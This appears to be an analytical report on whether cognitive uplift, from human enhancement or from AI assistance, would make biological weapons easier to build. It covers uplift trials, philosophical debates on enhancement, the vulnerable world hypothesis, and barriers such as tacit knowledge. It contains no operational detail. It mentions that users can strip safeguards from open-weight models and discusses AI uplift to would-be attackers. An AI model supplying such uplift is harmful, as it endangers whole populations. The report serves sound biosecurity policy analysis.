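# Would Greater Intelligence Make Biological Weapons Easier to Build?

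## Biological weapons, dual-use research and the meaning of uplift

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants. Making one that could kill on a large scale has so far taken trained scientists, laboratories and years of work. Some philosophers, biologists and technologists worry that this may change if intelligence becomes easier to obtain. In the simplest version of the worry, a smarter terrorist could build a deadly virus. The extra intelligence might come from enhancing the human mind, a possibility the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have warned about since 2008, or from an AI model that advises a person of ordinary ability.

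Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts the AI version plainly. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, observes that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and he fears that AI will hand the ability to people who already have the motive. Stated like that, the claim sounds like a single thought. It is really an argument with four premises:

1. Ability is what is missing. Some people would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and they do not because they cannot.
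2. Added ability would supply it. More intelligence, or a more intelligent adviser, would give such people what they lack.
3. Someone would use it.
4. Nothing else would stop them: no control on materials, no police inquiry, no public health response.

These claims imply that greater intelligence would bring deadly biological attacks. But the ability to carry one out can depend on knowledge, steady hands, money, colleagues and patience, and a better mind or a better adviser provides only some of these. So would-be attackers could well lack that ability, and more intelligence might still not give it to them.

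Most of the published disagreement is about individual premises. Amodei recalls critics who denied that AI would supply the missing ability. They said that the internet already held everything a model could tell an attacker, and later that models helped with theory but not with the whole process. Other critics dispute the premise that nothing else would stop an attack, pointing to checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei gives most credit to the objection that violent people may not want this weapon, or may not have the patience for months of work. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still obstacles for novices.

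The worry can be reasonable even if none of the premises is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each premise a probability of 70 per cent, taking the earlier ones as true. The probability of all four together is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. A sceptic who accepts three of those figures but gives the remaining premise 5 per cent arrives at less than 2 per cent. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The severity here could be very great, so even a probability below 2 per cent is not enough to dismiss the worry.

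### Pathogens, dual-use research and the treaty

In the same WHO framework, a pathogen is a biological agent that can cause disease in humans, other animals or plants. The most important distinction here is between contagious and non-contagious agents. A contagious agent passes from one victim to the next and can therefore cause an epidemic. If each case infects two more people, a single infection leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission, without further action by the attacker. A non-contagious agent harms only the people whom the attacker exposes. Toxins, which are poisons mostly from living things, are never contagious. They cannot reproduce and so cannot cause transmissible disease, according to a lexicon quoted on the United Nations' legal website. Some living agents, such as anthrax, do not ordinarily spread between people either.

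The division affects how much we can learn from past attacks. None of those that Amodei lists used a contagious agent, so the harm was confined to the people exposed. These attacks provide little direct evidence for or against the danger of a deliberate epidemic.

Most research that would help an attacker was done for good reasons. WHO calls research "dual-use" when scientists conduct it for peaceful and beneficial purposes but others could deliberately misuse the resulting knowledge, methods or products. For example, a study of how a virus evades immunity may guide vaccine design, but it may also interest someone who wants vaccines to fail. This definition covers a large part of microbiology, so WHO uses a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could easily use to cause harm with little or no modification. AI models that help biologists pose the same problem,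 since an attacker could use one to find out why an experiment failed just as well as a student could.

Under international law, whether work with biological agents is legal depends on its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction; the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. Member states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous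 pathogen to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. Members must also destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful uses, help nobody else acquire such weapons, and prevent their development on their own territory.

That last duty matters most for terrorism, because the Convention binds states and reaches private persons only through national law. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is aimed at acquisition by non-state actors. Membership of the Convention is nearly universal, with 189 states parties as of December 2025 according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the treaty has no inspectorate to help enforce it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the norm against biological weapons as strong but the 2025 talks on strengthening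 the treaty as deadlocked. Compliance and verification were still on the agenda when the working group met in August 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's blog, *Risky Business*, the group is expected to report to a review conference in 2027.

### Lone actors, organised groups and states

The word "terrorist" is too loose here, so this report distinguishes between lone actors, organised groups and states. From here on, "lone actor" means one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Lone actors rely on their own savings and whatever space they can rent or borrow, and they have nobody to take over the parts of the work they do badly. An organised group, such as a sect or an insurgent movement, has more members to share the work, an income from followers or businesses, and sometimes its own premises, but it has to hide all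 of this from the police. A state can pay a permanent staff, build specialised institutes and run a programme for decades under official secrecy.

The same aid benefits different kinds of actor differently. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, judge that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but remain short of practical skill. Organised groups are better placed to act on information because they can pool skills and equipment. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest improvement may count for more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced laboratories are available to exploit it. They also consider insiders, who already work in a laboratory and whose authorised access bypasses many of the checks that would catch an outsider.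 An insider may plan alone but still have access to an institution's facilities.

### Two sources of cognitive uplift

Cognitive uplift means any rise in an actor's effective problem-solving ability, whether from cognitive enhancement or AI assistance. Cognitive enhancement raises a person's own mental abilities through drugs, implants, genetic selection or other means. AI assistance does part of the thinking for a person without changing their own abilities. The two differ in ways that affect almost every later question, though they may look interchangeable if all that matters is whether a given problem gets solved.

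Genetic selection, drugs and AI differ in how soon they could take effect and how widely they could spread. Genetic selection for intelligence, even if it works, could not produce a trained virologist in much less than 25 years, because the child must grow up and study. Drugs act within hours, but nobody has shown that one can turn an average mind into an outstanding one. A new AI model reaches its users on the day of release. Biological enhancement must also be done one person at a time, whereas a developer can serve one model to any number of people. More than a billion people now use AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users at the start of 2026, though adoption was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

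AI models may be both the easiest and the hardest forms of cognitive uplift to control, depending on how they are released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and withdraw the model from everyone at once. Nobody can withdraw an enhanced mind, but implants and genetic selection pass through clinics, which governments can license. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, has no such checkpoint after release, and Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove its safeguards.

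Cognitive uplift from either source can raise the floor by letting more people do what experts already do, which increases the number of potential attackers. It can also raise the ceiling by letting the most capable people do something nobody could do before, which makes the worst possible attack worse. Chan and colleagues stress that no published study has yet shown an AI system designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish with experimental confirmation, so raising the ceiling is the more speculative concern on present evidence.

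*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), an early and influential use of the distinction, assigned the two effects to two kinds of software. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would mainly lower barriers for people without expertise. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help to design proteins and other biological agents, would mainly extend what sophisticated actors could do. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative and expected the two technologies to converge. They have since done so, and Bengio and colleagues describe general-purpose AI agents that operate specialised biological tools on a user's behalf. They also report a continuing debate over whether AI chiefly enables novices or makes experts more efficient. Helping experts work faster does not fit neatly into either half of the distinction.

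### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a given aid than with what was already available, usually the internet. A statement about uplift is therefore incomplete unless it names the person, the task, the aid and the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to bad actors in particular, and OpenAI for differences between model versions. It recommends the neutral term "treatment effect", because "uplift" implies an improvement when an aid may also make people worse at the task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework whose danger thresholds depend on "material uplift", and objects that the framework never specifies how much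 uplift is material.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 in 100 people succeed at some task with the internet alone, and 4 in 100 succeed when they also have an AI model. The risk ratio, which is the success rate in one group divided by the rate in the comparison group, is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The absolute gain is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. Statisticians borrow the word "risk" from medicine and use it for desirable outcomes as well as bad ones, as BMJ Best Practice's *Glossary of EBM terms* notes. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) treats ratios and differences as separate families of measure. Either can mislead on its own. Success also doubles if it rises from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100, but the gain is then 40 points. A rise from 40 in 100 to 42 in 100 is a gain of 2 points, as in the first example, but the ratio is only 1.05.

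Amodei writes that models in mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. How many more successes that would mean depends on the starting rate and the number of people who try. If the success rate doubled from a hypothetical 2% to 4%, fifty attempts would yield two successes on average instead of one, and five attempts would yield 0.2 instead of 0.1.

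The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift as much as the aid does. Some evaluators have suggested comparing a new model with models already on the market, which makes sense if the question is what one more release adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this comparison a slippery slope when it is used to decide whether to release a model. If each new model raised the success rate by a fifth over its predecessor's, no single increase would look alarming, but five releases would take the rate from 2 in 100 to about 5 in 100.

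Researchers prefer to measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which chance alone decides who receives the aid, so that the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Comparing the same people before and after they receive an AI model would not separate the model's effect from improvement through practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave one group of novices the internet and another the internet plus AI models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that people in the group without AI can go home and consult a commercial chatbot, which would make the measured uplift too small.

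Uplift trials are also limited by the tasks they can use. Researchers cannot legally or safely ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, and many have tested written plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) emphasises the large gap between describing a biological threat with an AI system's help and carrying out the design in a laboratory. Part of that gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and colleagues and find hard to put in writing. A trial may therefore measure uplift on its own task accurately without showing how much of it would carry over to a weapon.

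Finally, any trial gives an estimate, whose uncertainty can be expressed as a 95% interval. The method used to calculate this range would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study, if its assumptions hold. BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics* cautions that this does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true value lies inside one particular range. If the invented figures had come from a trial with 100 people in each group, a standard calculation would give an interval for the risk ratio of roughly 0.4 to 11, compatible with an aid that cuts success by more than half and with one that multiplies it tenfold. With 10,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 1.7 to 2.4. The trial that Hong and colleagues described in February 2026 as the largest public one of its kind had 153 participants in all.

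## The argument that smarter people would be more dangerous

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu set out the case against smarter people in 2008, in a paper on what they called the perils of cognitive enhancement. Neither philosopher objected to enhancement as such. Savulescu had even argued for a moral obligation to provide enhancements that greatly increase well-being, as Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, reminds her readers. What worried the two men was that intelligence is useful to everyone, including people who want to kill on a large scale. Their argument has four premises:

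1. Cognitive enhancement by drugs, implants or genetic intervention would speed up the growth of scientific knowledge, or its application.
2. As science advances, biological, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction become easier to make, and so come within reach of small groups and deranged individuals.
3. Any large population contains a few people who would use such weapons.
4. Causing harm on this scale is much easier than doing enough good to make up for it.

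Persson and Savulescu conclude that cognitive enhancement would raise the risk of "ultimate harm", meaning an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. They present this as one reason against enhancement and do not weigh it against the reasons in favour. They accept that the same premises apply to schools and universities. In their view, the growth of knowledge is bad for humanity even when it happens by traditional means, and it would be worse if enhancement sped it up.

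Greater intelligence could lead to an attack in two ways. The attacker could become smarter, or well-meaning enhanced scientists could publish discoveries that an attacker of ordinary ability then uses. Screening the people who receive an enhancement might keep it from a would-be attacker, but it would not stop an attacker from using published discoveries. Persson and Savulescu write mainly about the growth of knowledge, so their argument would still apply even if no terrorist were enhanced.

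Their remedy is moral enhancement, which means strengthening dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice, by biological or other means. They cite early findings that the hormone oxytocin and a common class of antidepressants promote trust and cooperation. They concede that a powerful enough method is probably a long way off, but if a safe and effective one existed, they would make it compulsory. Until then, they see a reason not to support cognitive enhancement, and if research on it goes ahead, they want research on moral enhancement to accompany it.

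Persson and Savulescu's book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) sets the argument within a longer account of human nature. It says that moral feelings evolved in small societies with simple tools, where people had to care about relatives and neighbours and could do little to affect anyone else. In a later restatement, they add that ordinary morality becomes much more demanding once technology can affect living conditions worldwide for centuries. The book discusses climate change alongside terrorism, but the two problems would require different kinds of moral enhancement. Climate change comes from billions of people who each do a little harm, so a modest improvement in the average person would help. A biological attack could come from one person far below the moral average, whom an improvement in that average might not affect.

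### What faster science would bring

Few critics deny that enhancement would speed up science. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, treat it as common ground that it may. But the claim is about enhancements that mostly do not exist, and it rests on the assumption that a shortage of ideas holds science back. Biologists also wait for cells to grow, for funding and for approval. Trials with novices have begun to test whether people who reason well do better at laboratory work.

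Fenton accepts that enhancement would speed up science, but argues against Persson and Savulescu that it would also speed up the science that protects us. Persson and Savulescu grant that better science might guard against asteroids and epidemics, but they think the danger of self-destruction outweighs this. They compare speeding up science to entering a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, which they say would be almost crazy. In this comparison, science slightly improves lives that are already good but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies soon.

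The comparison depends on the size of the prize. With a 2% chance of winning and a 1% chance of losing everything, the lottery breaks even on average if the prize is worth half of what the player owns. Fenton denies that the prize is small, because scientific progress could mean a great deal to the many people who live with disease, disability or crop failure. She also denies that staying out of the lottery is safe, because climate change may become irreversible before unenhanced scientists, economists and politicians find a way to deal with it. A natural pandemic would be an equally good example.

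In their reply, *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), Persson and Savulescu say that their case rests on giving special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe, and they defend doing so. This is a reasonable attitude to extinction, but it does not settle the dispute, because the slight risk of a natural plague that faster science would have stopped would deserve special weight too. The weighting favours Persson and Savulescu only if enhancement adds more catastrophic risk than it removes, and Fenton argues that it may remove more.

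Fenton also objects to the remedy. Biological moral enhancement needs large scientific advances, and cognitive enhancement would help scientists make them. Persson and Savulescu therefore appear to recommend holding back the research that could produce their own solution, a tension they admit. *The current debate*, a later assessment of the exchange, judges their 2011 reply largely successful but finds that it leaves this criticism unanswered, and proposes combining cognitive and moral enhancement in a single intervention. Gordon and Ragonese say the original proposal results in a "spinning wheel of delays", in which cognitive enhancement waits for moral enhancement, which waits for science that cognitive enhancement would have accelerated. They build on the philosopher John Harris, who had measured the harm of delay in premature deaths from diseases that enhanced researchers might have learned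 to cure.

Persson and Savulescu also claim that upbringing and culture have improved people's morals far more slowly than education has improved their knowledge. The science journalist Ronald Bailey disputes this in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, on the Oxford Martin School's website. He cites figures showing that England's annual murder rate fell fortyfold, from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6, while Western incomes rose nearly sixtyfold from the year 1000 to 2006. Average IQ scores in the United States rose by about 22 points between 1932 and 2002. Over a similar period, the number of international conflicts under way in a typical year fell from about six in the 1950s to less than one after 2000.

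These figures are good evidence against the idea that societies become more violent as they become smarter, but weaker evidence about rare individuals. A country of 60 million people with a murder rate of 0.6 per 100,000 still has 360 murders a year, and the number of people who want to kill thousands may not fall as much as ordinary killing does. Bailey's evidence also doesn't cover the possibility that attackers become fewer but each becomes able to do far more damage.

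### Whether moral enhancement could stop the last attacker

Harris and the philosopher Valerie Gray Hardcastle object that moral enhancement would have to reach every potential attacker, since one person might be enough. The strength of this objection depends on how hard the weapon is to make. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would try to cause a catastrophe, or 800 people in a world of 8 billion. Moral enhancement that worked on 99 per cent of them would leave eight. If each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one catastrophe falls from 55 per cent to less than 1 per cent. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, it falls from near certainty to 57 per cent. So imperfect moral enhancement would be valuable while the weapon remained very difficult to make, but would fail if it became easy, which is the situation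 Persson and Savulescu fear most.

Even the 99 per cent figure is generous, because people planning mass murder are unlikely to volunteer for a treatment that would change their minds, and an underground group could hide from a compulsory one. Persson and Savulescu need not claim that moral enhancement would catch everyone, since they offer it as a supplement to moral education and social reform. That is a fair reply, but other measures would still have to deal with the attackers whom moral enhancement misses.

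In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, Torres suggests that moral enhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of attacker and significantly worsen the threat from others. More compassion might make a person who enjoys cruelty harmless. But if someone believes that human beings cause most of the suffering on the planet, more compassion for animals and a stronger sense of justice might lead them to plan an attack. Altruism makes people act on their beliefs about what is good, and some of those beliefs are terrible. Torres concludes that moral enhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public.

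A more radical criticism is that no one can pursue cognitive and moral enhancement separately. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon argue that Persson and Savulescu treat cognitive enhancement as the accumulation of knowledge, when its proper aim is a mind that works well as a whole. Carter and Gordon imagine a man named Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his friendships collapse and he can no longer make everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind doesn't work well because he lacks practical wisdom, the knowledge of how to live well. They regard wisdom as both a cognitive and a moral good, so anyone who really aims to improve minds must also aim at some moral improvement. Moral enhancement, in turn, requires better reasoning.

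This is an attractive account of what enhancement should aim at, but it does little to reduce the danger. A would-be attacker could still use a drug that improved memory and concentration without adding wisdom, even if it fell short of cognitive enhancement in Carter and Gordon's full sense. They also explicitly reject the view that cognitive enhancement is enough for moral enhancement. Their argument gives a reason to hope that some enhanced people would be better people, but it does not show that the dangerous few would be.

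Gordon and Ragonese try to fix the original proposal by changing the order. Regulators would first give cognitive enhancement only to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, everyone else could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted the moral enhancement first. This would avoid the deadlock and still limit the number of enhanced people in the dangerous early period. But a researcher's job is weak evidence of character, and the first people enhanced would be scientists with institutional access, the insiders whom Chan and colleagues single out as able to bypass many checks. The scheme would also need every country with the technology to agree.

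Genetic enhancement may make it even harder to control which traits improve first. In comments on *Genomic emancipation*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who campaigns for genetic enhancement, says that personality is less heritable than IQ and harder to modify. If he is right, parents will be able to choose smarter children some time before they can choose kinder ones.

### The falling threshold

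Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about AI, expressed a similar fear as a joke. As Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* reports it, the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The joke plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Nobody has measured a minimum IQ for destroying the world, and there is no reason to think that one number could express it. The joke is still useful because it separates two processes that Persson and Savulescu do not distinguish, since people may become smarter or the task may become easier.

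Lowering the IQ needed to cause a catastrophe would increase the number of capable attackers exactly as much as raising everyone's IQ by the same number of points. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and scores roughly follow a bell curve. If a catastrophe required an IQ of 145, about 1 person in 740 would qualify. At Yudkowsky's rate, the threshold would fall to 130 in 22.5 years, and about 1 person in 44 would then qualify. Of the 800 would-be attackers imagined above, about one would meet the higher threshold and about 18 the lower, if they were as clever on average as everyone else.

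A general rise in intelligence benefits the epidemiologist, the vaccine designer and the detective as well as the attacker, whereas a published shortcut or a cheaper instrument may help the attacker without helping the detective. The two changes may also happen at different speeds. The rise in American scores that Bailey cites works out at a little under half a point every 18 months, so Yudkowsky's threshold would be falling about twice as fast as scores were rising. AI assistance contributes to both changes, because it lets individual users do more and speeds up the research that makes tasks easier for the next person.

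*Open problems in the law of mad science* discusses what the joke leaves out. The size and timing of the drop in the intelligence threshold cannot have been constant throughout history, so something must determine them. The post's guess is economic growth, which would mean that lifting people out of poverty also brings the danger closer. It also raises the question of whether population size matters. The threshold might sometimes rise as well, since governments can make materials harder to obtain and better public health can contain an outbreak that would otherwise have been a catastrophe.

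The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated the underlying idea more carefully. According to his definition, which Nielsen (2023) quotes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited capacity to stop individuals before they act, the world has a limited capacity to solve problems that require cooperation between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

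Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than 20 billion dollars in 2023 money, and nobody knew beforehand that the first bomb would take so large an effort. His hypothesis sets no date and does not require destruction to become steadily easier, since one unlucky discovery would be enough. Persson and Savulescu's proposal, moral enhancement, aims to change human motives, which are one of the three features in his scheme. Better policing and stronger international cooperation would address the other two. Moral enhancement is one possible way out of a vulnerable world, and people who doubt that it would work can still take the vulnerability seriously.

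Nielsen, a physicist by training, considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this sense, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is not. He argues that chance explores only a tiny fraction of what is possible, so its failure to hit on an easy way to destroy the world does not show that none exists, and that people who understand a subject can search it in a directed way. This supports Persson and Savulescu's claim that knowledge brings dangerous options within reach. Nielsen also describes a "friendly world", in which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and allows for positions in between.

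Nielsen notes that in biology, whether a simple and ruinous method exists depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of nature. This includes how well people's immune systems can respond to a particular agent. A world that is vulnerable to a pathogen can become less vulnerable when enough people are immune to it. The threshold in Yudkowsky's joke can therefore rise as well as fall, and defenders have some influence over it.

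### The case for making people smarter

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) means any method of making people substantially more intelligent. Advocates have in mind gains of around 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025), Yudkowsky himself sees HIA as a main way out of the danger from AI, because much smarter people might work out how to make AI safe. TsviBT is Benson-Tilsen's pen name. According to *Singularity crisis ahead?* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026), he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looking for ways to stop AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that he was not smart enough to find one. He doubts that anybody is.

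The movement is small but organised. About 100 people attended a meeting of the Berkeley Genomics Project in June 2025, and Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) found clear interest there in modifying embryos for intelligence as well as health. TsviBT's *New cause area* (March 2026) called for more money and attention for genetic methods. Despite his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom has seen "a strong prima facie case" for pursuing cognitive enhancement vigorously, because he thinks it could reduce many risks. Pocket's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* quotes that judgement, along with an estimate by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that ten rounds of embryo selection could raise IQ by up to 130 points. No one has tried this, and bodies and brains may not cope with traits so far outside the normal range.

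*Downside risks of genomic selection*, by Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT, 2022), lists the possibility that genetically selected people would invent dangerous technologies that others then misuse. Technology might also advance faster without humanity becoming much wiser, and people could misuse tools developed for genetic selection to create pathogens. Benson-Tilsen does not rank these possible harms, and he thinks the benefits may well outweigh them.

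Benson-Tilsen answers such worries mainly in the 2025 essay, which is about AI but makes arguments that also apply to biology. One is the reversal test, which Bostrom helped to devise. Would humanity be safer if people were less intelligent? Benson-Tilsen thinks not, and because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, he concludes that more intelligence would probably make humanity safer. Persson and Savulescu might reject the first step, since they believe that slower growth in knowledge would be safer in at least one respect. A less intelligent population would also inherit all of today's dangerous knowledge, with fewer people able to manage it. The test challenges the view that intelligence is dangerous in itself, but it cannot show how greater intelligence would affect a particular danger, such as biological attack.

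Another answer is that a powerful technology is safer when everyone has it, because the law-abiding majority becomes better at policing the minority with bad intentions. If only a few people have it, that minority may capture it and escape control. This is the most direct reply to the misuse objection, but the main reason to doubt it comes from Benson-Tilsen himself. His sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects arguments on the other side, not all of which he accepts. One is that greater intelligence may speed up regulation less than research, because regulators already know much of what they need to do and spend their time explaining, negotiating and waiting for others to agree. Most people alive today would also gain little from amplification. With genetic methods, the first enhanced generation might include brilliant graduate students decades before it included senior police officers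 and ministers.

The sequel also assumes that everyone would have access to amplification, because Benson-Tilsen considers it largely infeasible, and ethically fraught, to reserve it for good people. Would-be attackers would then have access too, and the defence depends entirely on how the majority responds.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is less trusting of enhanced humans. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes his argument that ensuring that they have good values is a deeper and less tractable problem than ensuring that an AI does. He expects the biological transformation to come much later than the one from AI, most likely in the last decades of this century. If he is right about the timing, enhanced humans matter less to the present risk of biological attack than AI assistance does.

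Benson-Tilsen's most interesting argument starts from the same premise as Persson and Savulescu's, that it is easier to hurt than to help. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do next. Persson and Savulescu infer that added ability is dangerous, but Benson-Tilsen infers that if doing good takes more understanding, then a shortage of intelligence holds back good projects more than bad ones, and extra intelligence should mostly help the good ones.

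Either inference can be right, depending on how difficult mass killing is today. If people of ordinary ability could already manage it, more intelligence would add few new attackers and would mainly help those who design cures. If it is slightly too hard for them, a modest increase in ability would let people build the weapon before they could develop the cure. Anyone who believes that harm is easy has to explain why so little has happened. Added ability is most dangerous if the explanation is that mass killing is still not quite easy enough, and least dangerous if it is that hardly anyone wants to do it.

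### Attack and defence in biology

Harris denies that great harm is always easier than great benefit, citing the campaigns against smallpox and polio. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, so ending it was a benefit on the scale of the worst imaginable attack. Persson and Savulescu reply that most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any given day, but very few individuals have a daily opportunity to save as many lives. Smallpox fits both views, because ending it was an enormous benefit that no individual could have achieved alone. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in 1977, after almost two centuries of manufacturing, spending and international organisation.

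Covid-19 vaccines also show that designing a good vaccine is not enough to protect a population. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days. American regulators authorised it in December. A smarter designer could have saved a few days out of eleven months. Most of the remaining time went on testing and production. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

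Intelligence still matters for defence. The vaccine took days to design because researchers had worked on the technology for decades. Greater intelligence can also shorten the later stages, for example by making trials more efficient or vaccines easier to store. But much of the benefit depends on work done before the emergency, so defenders would be at a disadvantage if a sudden rise in intelligence reached them and attackers at the same time.

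Better detection may help sooner. In an outbreak where each case infects two more, a single infection leads to 2,046 further cases over ten rounds of transmission. If health authorities stop the spread after seven rounds, there are only 254, almost nine-tenths fewer, before anyone has a vaccine. More capable analysts, human or artificial, might recognise an unusual cluster sooner, but only if clinics collect samples, laboratories test them, and officials are willing to act on an early and uncertain result.

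Non-contagious agents do not spread from person to person, so early warning helps mainly by getting treatment to people who have already been exposed. Better medicines could save many of them, provided that hospitals have the medicines in stock and enough staff to give them. However, contagious agents matter most for an argument about the end of civilisation.

Markets make the defenders' position worse. Nielsen notes that many forms of safety are close to public goods, which protect people whether or not they have paid, so private companies supply too little of them. A city that monitors its sewage for new viruses also protects its neighbours, who have no reason to pay for it. Bostrom recommends what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of outbreaks. The programmer Vitalik Buterin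 has proposed something similar and wants market incentives to support it. Nielsen thinks neither has worked out how to align markets with that aim, and he suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others. A general increase in intelligence would not solve this by itself, because clever people would still choose the work that pays best.

Attackers also need equipment, practice and time, and they have to work in secret. If those needs limit them more than a lack of ideas does, extra intelligence will help them build a weapon as little as it helped with the final eleven months of work on the Covid vaccine. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how much of each side's difficulty is intellectual. Defenders also have far more people and money, since every drug company and health ministry is on their side. They lose part of that advantage because they must protect whole populations,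 while an attacker can choose the time and place.

Recent writers lean towards the view that attackers would gain first. Amodei sees an asymmetry in biology because a contagious agent spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations very quickly. Benson-Tilsen's observation that rule-making speeds up less than research supports this view. Attackers do not need clinical trials, licences or public trust, so a new capability could help them before it produces an approved medicine. Neither writer estimates how long defenders would lag. The lag could be short if governments have already built factories and monitoring networks that can use a new design, but it could last for decades if they wait for an attack before building them.

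## What held back past weapons programmes

Earlier attempts to build biological weapons failed for reasons that had little to do with a lack of intelligence, which counts against the idea that greater intelligence would let people build them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, had university-trained scientists and ample funds, but its biological attacks still failed. The Soviet Union employed thousands of specialists for decades without getting some of the weapons it most wanted. Several scholars who have studied these programmes blame poor organisation and a shortage of hands-on skill. Two researchers at RAND reply that skill is a weaker barrier than it looks, because a good adviser can put much of it into words.

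### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, could not write instructions that would let a beginner ride steadily on the first try. Explicit knowledge can be written down for others to read, such as a formula or a published method. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but cannot fully express, and to Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1966 that scientists depend on traditions and learned practices as well as stated methods.

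Tacit knowledge in a laboratory includes the manual skill to perform a task consistently, which technicians acquire by doing it many times. It also includes the judgement that lets an experienced scientist guess which of many possible causes of a failed experiment to check first. Some tacit knowledge is held by a team, whose members each understand part of the work and know whom to ask about the rest.

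These forms roughly match a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses to describe potential attackers. Collins distinguishes somatic knowledge, which depends on the body, from communal knowledge, which depends on a group. A third kind, weak tacit knowledge, is what people could write down but have not. Much diagnostic judgement is of this kind, since an expert can often explain a diagnosis when asked.

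How strong a barrier tacit knowledge is depends partly on its definition. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, defines it as know-how that people cannot put into words. RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, define it as know-how that people cannot easily put into words, and which stops being tacit once somebody does. Written advice could never supply tacit knowledge under the first definition, but a sufficiently articulate adviser might supply a great deal of it under the second.

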